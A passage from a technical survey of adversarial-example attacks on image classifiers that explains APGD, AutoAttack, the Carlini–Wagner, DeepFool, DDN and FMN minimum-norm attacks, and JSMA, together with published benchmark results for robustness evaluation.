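The best fixed step size varies between networks. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found that with a fixed step the loss usually stops rising after a few iterations, often well below the highest loss other searches reach, so extra iterations add computation without strengthening the attack. Their alternative, Auto-PGD (APGD), starts with large steps to explore the budget and shortens them when progress stalls, so the user chooses only the number of iterations.

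APGD works as follows:

1. The first step size is 2ε, which in ℓ∞ is the full distance from one limit to the other.
2. Each move combines 75% of the new projected step with 25% of the previous move. This momentum keeps the large early steps from changing direction too abruptly.
3. At set checkpoints, the attack halves the step size if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss. It also halves it if the best loss has not improved since then and the step size did not change at that checkpoint.
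4. Whenever it halves the step size, it goes back to the best point found so far and continues from there.

The first checkpoint comes after 22% of the iterations. Each later interval is shorter than the one before it by 3% of the total, down to a minimum of 6%. In a run of 100 iterations, the checkpoints fall at 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. With a budget of 8/255, an attack that halves its step at each of the first seven checkpoints starts with steps of 16 brightness levels and ends with steps of an eighth of a level.

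Running the search without momentum on the bent classifier shows why halving the step and returning to the best point both help. With steps of 0.5, the first feature jumps between 0.25 and 0.75, and the lowest margin is 0.4. After one halving, it jumps between 0.25 and 0.5, and the lowest margin is 0.2, with the first feature at 0.5 and the others at 0.25. After the second halving, the search restarts from that point, and a step of 0.125 takes the first feature to 0.375 and lowers the margin to −0.1.

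Croce and Hein compared APGD with six versions of PGD on 43 networks, giving every attack the same number of iterations. The six versions used steps of ε/10, ε/4 or 2ε, each with and without momentum. With cross-entropy as the loss, APGD beat the best of the six on 32 networks. The average gain was small, with a mean robust accuracy of 54.00% under APGD and 54.84% under PGD with momentum and steps of ε/4, the strongest fixed setting overall. APGD's main benefit is that it doesn't need a step size tuned for each network. It lost mainly on networks with masked gradients, where steps of 2ε did best because they make PGD behave more like a random search.

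### Which loss to increase

Cross-entropy was the original choice for PGD, but its gradient can vanish. If z_y is the logit of the true class and p_i is the probability that softmax gives to class i, the gradient is

∇CE = (p_y − 1)∇z_y + Σ p_i ∇z_i,

where the sum runs over the wrong classes. As the network becomes certain of the true class, p_y approaches 1, the other probabilities approach 0, and every term shrinks. This is harmless while the values are merely small, since an ℓ∞ step uses only their signs. The attack stalls when the computer rounds them to exactly zero.

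Scaling up a network's logits is enough to cause this. The cat picture scores 5.0 for "cat" and 3.8 for "dog", so a softmax over just these two classes gives "dog" a probability of 23%. Multiplying all the logits by 100 leaves the label the same but lowers the probability of "dog" to about e⁻¹²⁰. That is too small for the single-precision numbers that networks normally use, so it becomes zero, which makes the gradient zero too.

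Croce and Hein found a published CIFAR-10 defence with this problem. It classified 81.30% of unaltered images correctly, and APGD with cross-entropy reduced this only to 79.67%, while other attacks reduced it to about 40%. Dividing the logits by a constant before running PGD also gave a much lower and more accurate figure.

The difference of logits, which is the negative of the margin, avoids softmax altogether. Carlini and Wagner made it popular, and papers often call it the CW loss. It still depends on the scale of the logits, so Croce and Hein proposed the difference of logits ratio (DLR), which divides by the gap between the highest and third-highest logits:

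DLR = −(z_y − highest wrong logit) / (highest logit − third-highest logit).

If the third class in the cat example scores 2.0, the DLR is −1.2/3.0 = −0.4. Multiplying all the logits by 100 gives −120/300, which is still −0.4. The DLR lies between −1 and 0 while the predicted label is right and becomes positive once it is wrong. It needs at least three classes.

Across the 43 networks compared, average robust accuracy under APGD was 54.00% with cross-entropy, 49.46% with the difference of logits and 48.53% with the DLR. On individual networks, the difference of logits was up to 21 points worse than the DLR and at most 5 points better. Cross-entropy remains useful against defences that add randomness to the classifier, because pushing the network's confidence in the true class as low as possible makes the randomness less likely to restore the right label.

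The DLR loss also has a targeted version, which pushes the image towards one chosen wrong class at a time. It gave lower robust accuracy than the ordinary version on 35 of 36 networks for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, once by more than 12 points. Part of the difference may come from extra computation, since Croce and Hein ran the targeted version for nine target classes and the ordinary one from five random starts.

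No loss is best on every network, so Antoniou and colleagues switched between losses during a single run. Switching beat PGD with any single one of the losses on all 25 networks they tested.

### Searching outside an ℓ1 budget first

PGD needs more adjustment for ℓ1. The steepest ℓ1 step changes only the value with the largest gradient, which is slow in an image with 3,072 values. The box constraint prevents any value from moving by more than 1, so with the usual budget of 12, the steepest step has to change at least 12 values. *Mind the Box* (Croce and Hein, 2021) calculates that the expected number is more than twice the budget. Its attack, ℓ1-APGD, begins by changing a fifth of all values at each step, then reduces that number based on how many values the best perturbation so far has changed.

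Earlier ℓ1 attacks projected onto the budget first and then clipped to the valid range, which can waste much of the budget. Suppose the budget is 1, values can't exceed 1, and a step tries to raise one value from 0.9 by 1 and another from 0.5 by 0.5. Projecting onto the budget reduces the changes to 0.75 and 0.25, and clipping then cuts the 0.75 to 0.1, so the attack uses only 0.35 of the budget. The nearest point that meets both limits has changes of 0.1 and 0.5, a total of 0.6. Croce and Hein compute this exact projection in about the same time as the approximate one, and it made almost every attack they tried stronger.

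ℓ1-APGD then searches in three phases with shrinking budgets:

| Share of iterations | Budget | Budget when ε = 12 |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 3ε | 36 |
| 30% | 2ε | 24 |
| 40% | ε | 12 |

At the start of the second and third phases, the attack projects its current result onto the smaller budget and continues from there. Only perturbations from the last phase are certain to respect the real limit, so stopping the search early may produce an invalid result.

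The larger budgets help because the set of perturbations allowed by an ℓ1 limit has sharp corners and edges, where many values are unchanged, and the most damaging perturbations tend to lie there. A search confined to the real budget may take many steps to reach the right edge. In a larger budget, the same points are in the interior, so the search can approach them from any side. Shrinking the budget then brings the search back near a good region.

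Croce and Hein tested this on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and 12 networks, with a budget of 12. With 100 iterations, ℓ1-APGD produced the lowest robust accuracy of all the attacks on 11 of the networks. On two networks they examined more closely, a version without the larger budgets needed only 25 iterations to beat older PGD attacks that ran for 100, and adding the larger budgets improved the results further. The twelfth network had masked gradients, and an attack that doesn't use gradients reduced its accuracy to 20.2%, compared with 41.4% for ℓ1-APGD.

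### AutoAttack

Masked gradients are the main reason to use several different attacks. Croce and Hein (2020) combined four into AutoAttack, a fixed set with no settings to tune. Two are versions of APGD. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest successful perturbation, and the fourth, Square Attack, uses only the model's scores. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it.

| Member | Search | Passes per image |
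|---|---|---|
| APGD with cross-entropy | 1 run of 100 steps | 200 |
| APGD with targeted DLR | 9 target classes, 100 steps each | 1,800 |
| FAB, targeted | 9 target classes, 100 steps each | 2,700 |
| Square Attack | 5,000 queries | 5,000 |

Each step of FAB takes two forward passes and one backward pass, according to *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019). Running all four attacks on an image therefore takes about 9,700 passes, compared with 40 for one 20-step run of PGD. More than half of the 9,700 are queries by Square Attack, which needs no backward passes.

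Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 networks from published defences that involve no randomness. It gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper for 48 of them, by more than 10 points in 13 cases and by more than 30 in eight. For the other network, it came within 0.03 points of the published figure, which came from a PGD attack with 180 restarts of 200 steps, or about 72,000 passes per image. AutoAttack lowered the reported robust accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' networks by only 3.0 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.1 on MNIST, which fits their view that PGD already finds most of the adversarial examples there are to find on such networks.

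Every attack in the ensemble except APGD with the DLR loss failed badly on at least one network, and that attack was never more than 12 points behind the best. One defence kept 89.48% accuracy under APGD with cross-entropy and 0.00% under APGD with the DLR loss. On another, FAB found no adversarial examples, the two APGD attacks reduced accuracy to 39.99% and 32.34%, and Square Attack reduced it to 20.44%. Accuracy under all the attacks combined was 18.50%, because they succeeded on partly different images.

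Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test. Its fixed settings make results comparable but prevent it from adapting to an unusual defence, so researchers may still need to design an attack for that defence.

AutoAttack is still a standard attack. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) calls it the standard tool of RobustBench, and *FastAT Benchmark* (2026) uses it alongside PGD with 10, 20 and 50 steps. The two attacks can give very different results. In *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio*, one training method scores 51.31% under 50 steps of PGD and 42.43% under AutoAttack, both at a budget of 8/255.

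AutoAttack is too strong for some purposes. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), a comparison of image classifiers, found that AutoAttack pushed nearly all networks without adversarial training below 10% accuracy, so it ranked the networks with FGSM and PGD instead. A smaller ε would have been a better solution, because a ranking based on weaker attacks favors networks whose adversarial examples are hard to find as well as networks that are robust.

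### Getting similar results for less

Several researchers have tried to reduce the computation required. With 100 steps and no restarts, or about 200 passes per image, Antoniou and colleagues' loss-switching method was stronger on CIFAR-10 than any one of AutoAttack's three gradient-based attacks. They did not show that it can replace the full AutoAttack set, and because it relies on gradients, it is still vulnerable to gradient masking.

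*Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) used a reduced version of AutoAttack that left out FAB and ran the gradient attacks for 40 steps instead of 100. It tested a fixed quarter of the CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 test images. The accuracies it reports are about 0.5 points higher than those on RobustBench. If the other settings stayed at their standard values, the attack used about 5,800 passes per image instead of 9,700, and the whole evaluation used about 15% of the original number of passes.

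The 0.5-point gap is a rough estimate of how much the shorter attack misses. Robust accuracy measured on 2,500 images, a quarter of the CIFAR-10 test set, has a standard error of nearly one point, so the choice of images could explain the whole gap, or the true gap could be somewhat larger. This matters less when comparing models under identical conditions, because every model is tested on the same images.

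Another approach makes each step faster. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues, 2026) replaced FGSM's backward pass with a gradient predicted from the network's internal activations. On language models, this produced 532% more successful attacks per unit of time but a lower success rate per attempt.

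## Finding the smallest budget that works

To find the smallest successful perturbation, an attacker can repeat a fixed-budget attack with different budgets, add the perturbation's size to the loss, or adjust the budget during a single run. These methods suit the ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms, but minimising the number of changed pixels usually requires a different kind of search.

### Doubling and bisecting the budget

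To compare fixed-budget attacks with minimum-norm ones in *AttackBench*, Cinà and colleagues ran each fixed-budget attack repeatedly on the same image. The next run doubles ε after a failure and halves it after a success. Once a budget has failed and a larger one has worked, each further run tests the midpoint between the largest budget that failed and the smallest that worked. The search makes ten runs per image, starting from an ε of 1/255 in ℓ∞, 1 in ℓ2 and 10 in ℓ1.

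Suppose that the smallest ℓ∞ perturbation that changes an image's label is 5.3/255. The ten runs then go as follows, in brightness levels out of 255:

| Run | ε | Result | Threshold lies between |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | fails | 1 and unknown |
| 2 | 2 | fails | 2 and unknown |
| 3 | 4 | fails | 4 and unknown |
| 4 | 8 | succeeds | 4 and 8 |
| 5 | 6 | succeeds | 4 and 6 |
| 6 | 5 | fails | 5 and 6 |
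| 7 | 5.5 | succeeds | 5 and 5.5 |
| 8 | 5.25 | fails | 5.25 and 5.5 |
| 9 | 5.375 | succeeds | 5.25 and 5.375 |
| 10 | 5.3125 | succeeds | 5.25 and 5.3125 |

The search returns 5.3125/255, which is almost exactly right. It is less precise for very robust images because doubling uses more of the runs. If the threshold is 40.5/255, the search first succeeds on the seventh run, at 64/255. The last three runs test 48/255, 40/255 and 44/255, and the search returns 44/255, which is about 9% too large.

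The ten runs share 2,000 forward and backward passes, so each run gets 200 passes, or about 100 gradient steps. An attack that tested only one ε could take 1,000 steps with the same number of passes.

Short runs can miss adversarial examples, which can make the bisection's result too large but never too small. If the run at 6/255 misses the adversarial examples that exist there, the search treats 6/255 as below the threshold. It then tests 7, 6.5, 6.25, 6.125 and 6.0625, succeeds every time, and reports 6.0625/255, which is 14% too large. If the run at 8/255 misses instead, the search goes up to 16/255, works back down, and ends at 8.25/255, which is 56% too large.

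Random restarts can weaken the search for the smallest budget that works, even though they strengthen an attack at a single ε. The ART library runs APGD from five random points by default, while the original code uses one. The extra starts use up the allowed passes through the model before the search can reach smaller budgets. Cinà and colleagues give an attack a score of 100% if, for every image, it matches the smallest perturbation that any tested attack found. For ℓ1 attacks on CIFAR-10, the original APGD scored 90.9% and ART's version 26%.

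Searching for the smallest budget is also harder when an attack processes images in batches, because each image has its own threshold and so needs its own ε. Of the six libraries in *AttackBench*, only AdvLib supports a separate ε for each image.

### Adding the perturbation's size to the loss

The oldest attack on deep networks used a penalty instead of a limit. Szegedy and colleagues chose a target class and minimised

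c‖δ‖ + loss(x + δ),

where the loss is the cross-entropy for the target class, so it falls as the network becomes more confident in that class. They used L-BFGS, an optimisation method that estimates the curvature of a function from recent gradients, in a version that keeps pixel values between 0 and 1. The attack is therefore usually known as the L-BFGS attack.

The weight c sets how heavily the attack penalises the size of the perturbation. If c is too large, the optimisation favours a tiny perturbation that leaves the label unchanged, and if it is too small, the attack succeeds with a larger perturbation than it needs. The attack runs the optimisation for several values of c to find the largest one that still produces the target label. (Szegedy and colleagues wrote that they searched for the minimum c, which would be right if c multiplied the loss instead.) This search would find the exact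 minimum perturbation if the loss were convex, with a single valley, but a deep network's loss isn't.

Carlini and Wagner moved the weight to the other term. Their ℓ2 attack minimises

‖δ‖₂² + c · f(x + δ),

where f is the amount by which the target class trails the highest-scoring other class, or zero once the target class is ahead. In the untargeted version, f is the margin while the label is correct and zero after it changes.

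The linear classifier with weights (4, 2, 1, 1) and a margin of 1.2 shows how c affects the attack. While the margin is positive, the best perturbation for a given c is −c/2 times the weights, which leaves a margin of 1.2 − 11c. With c = 0.05, the attack stops at a margin of 0.65, because reducing the margin further would increase the size term more than it would decrease the margin term. The attack reaches the decision boundary only if c is at least 1.2/11, or about 0.109. It then finds the shortest possible perturbation, of length 0.256.

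In this example a larger c gives the same answer, since f stops decreasing at the boundary. In a deep network, a large c makes the first steps reduce f as fast as possible, regardless of the perturbation's size, and the search can then settle on a poor solution. On MNIST, Carlini and Wagner found that the attack rarely succeeded with c below 0.1. With c above 1 it always succeeded, but the perturbations were larger. They therefore look for the smallest c that works. In 70% of cases, this gave a perturbation within 5% of the best one they could find with any c, and in 98% of cases it was within 30%.

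### What the weight search costs

No single value of c suits every image. For a linear classifier, the smallest c that works is twice the margin divided by the squared length of the weight vector, so it depends on how confident the classifier is and how steeply its scores change. *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* (Rony, Hafemann and colleagues, 2018) reports the best c for each MNIST image. The values ranged from 2⁻¹¹ to 2⁵, a factor of about 65,000, and were often larger for networks with adversarial training.

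Each trial value of c requires a complete optimisation. Carlini and Wagner used 20 values with 10,000 steps each, for a total of 200,000 steps per image. That takes about 400,000 passes, 200 times what *AttackBench* allows. Many of those steps improved the result little, since the optimiser was usually close to its final result after 1,000. Rony and colleagues used nine values of c and stopped each optimisation once it no longer improved, but the attack still computed an average of 54,007 gradients per image on MNIST.

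Reducing the search weakens the attack. Rony and colleagues limited the attack to 100 steps per image, tuned its settings for each dataset, and measured how often it could reach the hardest target class for each MNIST image. It succeeded 69.9% of the time with four values of c and 25 steps for each, but only 31.7% of the time with a single c and 100 steps. The full search succeeded on every image.

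Carlini and Wagner also compared seven choices of f, and those based on logits did best. In their main setup on MNIST, cross-entropy gave perturbations about 25% longer on average than the difference of logits. Much of this gap arises because the gradient of the target class's probability grows during the search. It averaged 2⁻²⁰ at the original images and 2⁻¹ at the nearest adversarial examples, about half a million times more, so a c large enough to start the search is far too large by the end.

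Carlini and Wagner keep pixel values valid by optimising a new variable w for each value and setting the pixel to ½(tanh(w) + 1). This lies between 0 and 1 for any w, so the attack doesn't need to clip pixel values and can use a standard optimiser (they chose Adam).

### Penalties for ℓ∞ and ℓ1

The penalty approach works poorly in ℓ∞ because the norm depends only on the largest change. Suppose two values have changed by 0.50 and 0.49. The penalty reduces only the first change, while the loss may increase the second, so that after one step the second is larger. Carlini and Wagner found that gradient descent could go back and forth like this with almost no progress.

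They replaced the norm with a penalty on every change that exceeds a limit τ:

c · f(x + δ) + Σ max(δᵢ − τ, 0).

The limit τ starts at 1. Whenever the attack brings every change below τ, it multiplies τ by 0.9 and continues from the perturbation it has just found, and it stops when it can't. The weight c starts very low and doubles until the attack succeeds. The limit takes 33 reductions to fall from 1 to below 8/255, and its final value is only accurate to about 10%.

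Carlini and Wagner compared the penalty attack with a simpler method, which repeated the basic iterative method at different values of ε and kept the smallest that worked. The penalty attack had only a modest advantage on CIFAR-10. For random target classes, its average ℓ∞ perturbation was 0.013, against 0.014 for the repeated attack. For the hardest target class, the averages were 0.019 and 0.023. For the easiest, the repeated attack did better, with 0.0078 against 0.0092.

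*EAD* (2017) extends the penalty approach to ℓ1. It minimises

c · f(x + δ) + ‖δ‖₂² + β‖δ‖₁.

Statisticians call this combination of ℓ1 and squared ℓ2 penalties an elastic net. Ordinary gradient descent would leave many tiny changes, so after each gradient step EAD sets every change smaller than β to zero and shrinks the others by β. With β = 0.01, changes of 0.15, −0.04 and 0.006 become 0.14, −0.03 and 0. This concentrates the perturbation on fewer values, but the attack still has to search for c.

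### Stepping straight to the boundary

DeepFool needs neither a budget nor a weight, because it steps repeatedly to where the boundary would be if the classifier were linear. With more than two classes, it also has to choose a boundary, so Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues estimate the distance to each wrong class by dividing the gap between the two scores by the length of the gradient of that gap. The class with the second-highest score isn't always the nearest. In the cat picture, the score for "dog" is 1.2 below the score for "cat", and a third class is 3.0 below. If the gradients of these gaps have lengths of 4.7 and 15, the estimated distances are 0.26 and 0.20, so DeepFool steps toward the third class. The comparison requires the gradient of every class's score, so each step on a ten-class network takes up to ten backward passes.

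Under the ℓ∞ norm, each DeepFool step is an FGSM step whose size the attack computes. Because the attack often ends exactly on the decision boundary, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues multiply the final perturbation by 1.02 to push the input across.

DeepFool is much faster than the L-BFGS attack. On one MNIST network, it took 110 milliseconds per image, while L-BFGS took more than four seconds and found perturbations about 25% larger. On a larger CIFAR-10 network, DeepFool took 1.1 seconds per image and L-BFGS took more than 50 seconds, and their perturbations were nearly the same size.

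DeepFool stops at the first adversarial example it reaches. On the classifier with one bend, where the first weight falls from 4 to 1, it stopped at a length of 0.372, although 0.340 was enough. The gap can be much larger on robust networks. Rony and colleagues attacked Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network and counted the images for which each attack found no adversarial perturbation of ℓ2 length 1.5 or less. By this measure, the network was 93.1% accurate under DeepFool, 73.0% under Carlini and Wagner's attack and 69.9% under Rony and colleagues' own attack, DDN.

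### Adjusting the radius after every step

DDN stands for Decoupled Direction and Norm. It keeps the perturbation on a sphere around the original image and changes the sphere's radius after every gradient step, so it can search for a good direction and a small size in the same run. Each iteration has four parts:

1. Compute the gradient g of the cross-entropy at the current point, and add a step of length α in its direction: δ ← δ + α · g/‖g‖₂.
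2. If the current point is adversarial, shrink the radius: ε ← (1 − γ)ε. Otherwise enlarge it: ε ← (1 + γ)ε.
3. Rescale the perturbation to the new radius: δ ← ε · δ/‖δ‖₂.
4. Clip the pixel values to the range from 0 to 1.

The attack returns the smallest adversarial perturbation it found. Rony and colleagues start with a radius of 1 and set γ to 0.05, so the radius changes by 5% at each iteration. The step length α falls gradually from 1 to 0.01.

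On the linear classifier, the first gradient already gives the best direction, so only the radius has to change. The true minimum is 0.2558.

| Iteration | Radius | Label at the new point |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0500 | wrong |
| 2 | 0.9975 | wrong |
| 3 | 0.9476 | wrong |
| … | … | wrong |
| 28 | 0.2629 | wrong |
| 29 | 0.2497 | right |
| 30 | 0.2622 | wrong |
| 31 | 0.2491 | right |
| 32 | 0.2615 | wrong |

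The radius grows once, because the original image isn't adversarial, and then shrinks for 28 iterations until it is too small for the attack to succeed. After that, the attack alternates between success and failure. An increase followed by a decrease multiplies the radius by 1.05 × 0.95 = 0.9975, so each successful radius is 0.25% smaller than the one before. By iteration 48, the attack has succeeded at a radius of 0.2564, within about 0.2% of the minimum. In a deep network, the direction of the perturbation also has to improve, and the gradient steps move the perturbation around the sphere while the radius changes.

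The value of γ comes from how image files store brightness. The smallest possible change to an image is changing one brightness value by one level, which has an ℓ2 length of 1/255. Because the attack rounds to whole levels, the radius must be able to fall from 1 to below 1.5/255. To do this in 100 iterations, it has to shrink by about 5% each time.

Rony and colleagues tested DDN on 1,000 images from each of three datasets. The table gives the median ℓ2 size of the perturbations, with the average number of gradients per image in brackets.

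| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini–Wagner, 9 weights, up to 10,000 steps each | 1.412 (54,007) | 0.145 (36,009) | 0.398 (21,309) |
| Carlini–Wagner, 1 weight, up to 100 steps | 1.641 (100) | 0.162 (91) | 0.959 (48) |
| DeepFool | 2.291 (98) | 0.150 (25) | 0.266 (41) |
| DDN, 100 steps | 1.451 (100) | 0.133 (100) | 0.323 (100) |
| DDN, 1,000 steps | 1.434 (1,000) | 0.132 (1,000) | 0.319 (1,000) |

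With 100 steps, DDN found perturbations no more than 3% larger than those from the full Carlini–Wagner search on MNIST, and smaller ones on the other two datasets. Attacking the 1,000 ImageNet images took just under ten minutes with DDN and more than 35 hours with the full Carlini–Wagner search. Running DDN for 1,000 steps made its perturbations only about 1% smaller.

DeepFool had the smallest median perturbation on ImageNet, but it failed on 1.5% of the images and its mean was higher than that of DDN with 1,000 steps. DDN rounded its images to whole brightness levels at every step, which makes very small perturbations harder to find. On MNIST, DeepFool failed on almost a quarter of the images.

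A search this short takes little enough computation to use in adversarial training. Rony and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on DDN's examples, with perturbations limited to an ℓ2 length of 1. Against the strongest of three attacks at a length of 0.5, the network was 67.6% accurate, compared with 56.1% for Mądry and colleagues' network. The comparison favours the new network because Mądry and colleagues had trained theirs against ℓ∞ attacks.

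### Estimating the distance before tightening

DDN works only in ℓ2, and it can waste many iterations if its first radius is far from the right one. Pintor, Brendel and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints*, addressed both problems with an attack called FMN. It uses the margin m as its loss and sets the budget in one of three ways:

| Situation | New budget |
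|---|---|
| No adversarial example found yet | ‖δ‖ₚ + m/‖∇m‖_q |
| Found one earlier, but the current point isn't adversarial | (1 + γ)ε |
| Current point is adversarial | the smaller of (1 − γ)ε and the best size so far |

The first rule adds the distance given by the linear classifier formula to the distance already covered. Its q is 1 for ℓ∞ perturbations, 2 for ℓ2 and ∞ for ℓ1. The rule needs no extra passes because the attack has already computed the margin and its gradient. After setting the budget, FMN takes a gradient step, projects the perturbation back onto the budget if it exceeds it, and clips the pixel values.

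In an example that combines the rules, the attack on the bent classifier uses ℓ2 steps of length 1 and a γ of 0.05. The smallest successful perturbation has a length of 0.340.

| Iteration | How FMN sets the budget | Budget | Margin after the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | estimate from the original image | 0.256 | 0.355 |
| 2 | new estimate | 0.390 | −0.123 |
| 3 | tighten by 5% | 0.370 | −0.079 |
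| 4 | tighten by 5% | 0.352 | −0.031 |
| 5 | tighten by 5% | 0.334 | 0.016 |
| 6 | loosen by 5% | 0.351 | −0.028 |

The first estimate is too small because it doesn't account for the bend. The second is too large, but it produces an adversarial example, and from then on FMN only has to shrink the perturbation. By the fourth iteration, the perturbation is smaller than DeepFool's final one.

With a constant γ, the budget would keep jumping by 5% around the boundary. FMN reduces γ along a cosine curve, slowly at first, then faster, then slowly again, so the jumps shrink and the budget settles. The step length follows a similar curve.

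FMN also leaves a perturbation alone if it already fits the budget, whereas DDN always stretches or shrinks it to match the radius exactly. Pintor and colleagues argue that stretching is a problem in other norms, especially sparse ones, because it keeps the attack from exploring nearby points.

Pintor and colleagues compared FMN with four other minimum-norm attacks on seven networks, using 1,000 test images from MNIST or CIFAR-10 for each. They gave every attack at least 1,000 forward passes per run and tried 10 to 16 settings or starting points. FMN generally found smaller perturbations in less time than the other attacks in ℓ1 and ℓ∞. In ℓ2 it was about as good as the best of them, so its main advantage over DDN is that it covers more norms.

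### Moving along the boundary

Two of the attacks in that comparison, FAB and the Brendel–Bethge attack, search mostly near the decision boundary. They move along it towards the point closest to the original image.

FAB, one of the four attacks in AutoAttack, approximates the nearby decision boundary by a plane, as DeepFool does. DeepFool steps from its current point to the plane without accounting for its distance from the original image, whereas FAB steers each step back towards the original. FAB also continues after finding an adversarial example, so it can correct early steps that took it unnecessarily far from the original image.

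The Brendel–Bethge attack starts from an image that the network already assigns to a different class from the original, such as a photograph of something else. It finds the decision boundary between the two images, then uses gradients to follow that boundary towards the original. Some black-box attacks follow the boundary in a similar way using only the model's predicted labels.

Pintor and colleagues note that both attacks need relatively few steps, but that each step requires solving a fairly computationally demanding optimisation problem. Counting passes through the network therefore underestimates their running time.

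The Brendel–Bethge attack also needs a valid starting point. Cinà and colleagues found that its original code crashes unless every image in the batch has one. The version in the Foolbox library produced adversarial examples for only 38% to 43% of CIFAR-10 images, depending on the norm. A minimum-norm attack has no size limit and could always replace the image with one from another class, so a success rate this low suggests a fault in the code or its settings rather than a robust network.

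FMN can also start from a misclassified image. If it does, it first takes ten bisection steps along the line between that image and the original to get close to the decision boundary.

### Tuning FMN on twelve robust networks

FMN still has settings to choose, and the defaults can make a network look more robust than it is. Mura, Floris and colleagues (2025) automated the choice in *HO-FMN*. They combined three losses (cross-entropy, the difference of logits and the DLR) with four ways of taking and shrinking the steps, giving 12 configurations. For each configuration and network, they ran 32 trials to find the settings, such as the step size, that made the median ℓ∞ perturbation as small as possible. They used widely spread settings for the first eight trials, then chose the rest using a statistical model of the results so far.

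They also simplified the attack by starting with an unlimited budget instead of a distance estimate, because the estimate would need an extra backward pass with other losses. In preliminary tests, the estimate had made the first steps more efficient without changing the final result much.

Mura and colleagues then attacked nine CIFAR-10 networks and three ImageNet networks from RobustBench, using 1,000 images not used in the tuning. The table gives robust accuracy in percent, at a budget of 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet. The APGD column shows the lower of its results with the cross-entropy and DLR losses, without restarts.

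| Network | Default FMN | Tuned FMN, top-ranked | Tuned FMN, best of three | APGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 1 | 74.4 | 72.4 | 71.7 | 71.8 |
| CIFAR-10, 2 | 71.6 | 68.8 | 68.3 | 68.7 |
| CIFAR-10, 3 | 70.4 | 68.3 | 67.8 | 68.4 |
| CIFAR-10, 4 | 68.0 | 66.1 | 65.7 | 66.1 |
| CIFAR-10, 5 | 67.9 | 65.2 | 65.2 | 65.6 |
| CIFAR-10, 6 | 66.4 | 63.3 | 63.3 | 63.1 |
| CIFAR-10, 7 | 67.2 | 63.8 | 63.8 | 64.7 |
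| CIFAR-10, 8 | 63.9 | 61.8 | 61.8 | 61.6 |
| CIFAR-10, 9 | 63.5 | 59.6 | 59.6 | 61.0 |
| ImageNet, 1 | 61.9 | 59.7 | – | 60.8 |
| ImageNet, 2 | 61.9 | 60.0 | – | 60.5 |
| ImageNet, 3 | 61.4 | 58.8 | – | 59.4 |

Tuning strengthened the attack on every network, with the top-ranked configuration lowering accuracy by 1.9 to 3.9 points more than default FMN. The DLR loss was the most successful. Combined with ordinary gradient descent and a cosine step-size schedule, it ranked first on six of the nine CIFAR-10 networks.

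The advantage over APGD is smaller. Mura and colleagues report that tuned FMN beat APGD on all but two CIFAR-10 networks, which is true if we count the best of three configurations. The top-ranked configuration alone beat APGD on four of the nine networks, tied on one and lost on four. Many of the differences are also tiny, as 0.1 points is a single image. On ImageNet, the top-ranked configuration beat APGD on all three networks.

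FMN also covers every ε in a single run. For comparable results from APGD, Mura and colleagues ran it five times on a batch of 128 images, bisecting the range from 0 to 32/255 separately for each image. This took 18 to 20 seconds, depending on the loss, while tuned FMN took about five seconds. The median perturbation was 0.054 with APGD and 0.053 with FMN, but this difference means little because five bisections can only locate a threshold to within one brightness level, or about 0.004.

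Those times leave out the tuning, which took about 263 seconds for one configuration. FMN saves 13 to 15 seconds per batch, so it makes up the tuning time after 18 to 20 batches, or roughly 2,500 images. Tuning all 12 configurations would take about 12 times as long, and the tuning has to be repeated for each new network. For a small test on one network, bisecting with APGD can therefore be faster overall.

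## Building up or pruning the set of changed pixels

Sparse attacks that set no limit on the number of changed pixels or features work in one of two ways. Some add changes to the original image until the label flips. Others first change the whole image, then remove every change that isn't needed to keep the label flipped.

### Why the smallest set is hard to find

A 32×32 image has 1,024 pixels, which form about 524,000 pairs, 178 million sets of three and 5 × 10⁴¹ sets of 20. An attack that tried every set would also have to search for the most damaging new values for each one. *SparseFool* (Modas, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2018) notes that minimising the number of changed pixels is NP-hard, so no known algorithm can solve every case in time polynomial in the number of pixels.

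Gradient search also can't minimize the ℓ0 count directly. Each value adds 1 to the count as soon as it changes at all, and changing it further adds nothing, so the slope is zero everywhere except at that jump.

A linear classifier with two classes is an easy exception. Changing a feature can reduce the margin by at most the size of its weight times the distance the feature can move before it reaches 0 or 1. These reductions add up, so changing features in descending order of this product until the label flips gives the smallest possible set. In a deep network, changing one pixel alters the effect of changing another, so the order may be wrong after the first choice.

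### JSMA

The first sparse attack on neural networks was the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), which Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) introduced in *The Limitations of Deep Learning*. It is a targeted attack. At each step it computes the Jacobian, which contains the gradient of every class's score with respect to every feature. If the attack works by raising features, it gives feature i the saliency score

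Sᵢ = (∂z_t/∂xᵢ) · |Σ ∂z_j/∂xᵢ|,

where z_t is the score of the target class and the sum runs over all the other classes. A feature scores zero if raising it would lower the target's score or raise the combined score of the others.

JSMA changes the feature with the highest saliency by a fixed amount, often to its limit, and then computes a new Jacobian. According to *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), it stops when the label changes or the number of changed features reaches a cap. Papernot and colleagues reached the target label in 97% of attempts on handwritten digits, changing 4.02% of the features on average, or about 32 of 784 pixels.

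A second version, which *Probabilistic Jacobian-based Saliency Maps Attacks* (2020) describes as more effective, changes two features at a time. A pair can pass the test even if neither feature passes alone. Suppose that raising one feature adds 3 to the target's score and 1 to the others, while raising a second subtracts 1 from the target's score and 3 from the others. Raising both adds 2 to the target's score and subtracts 2 from the others.

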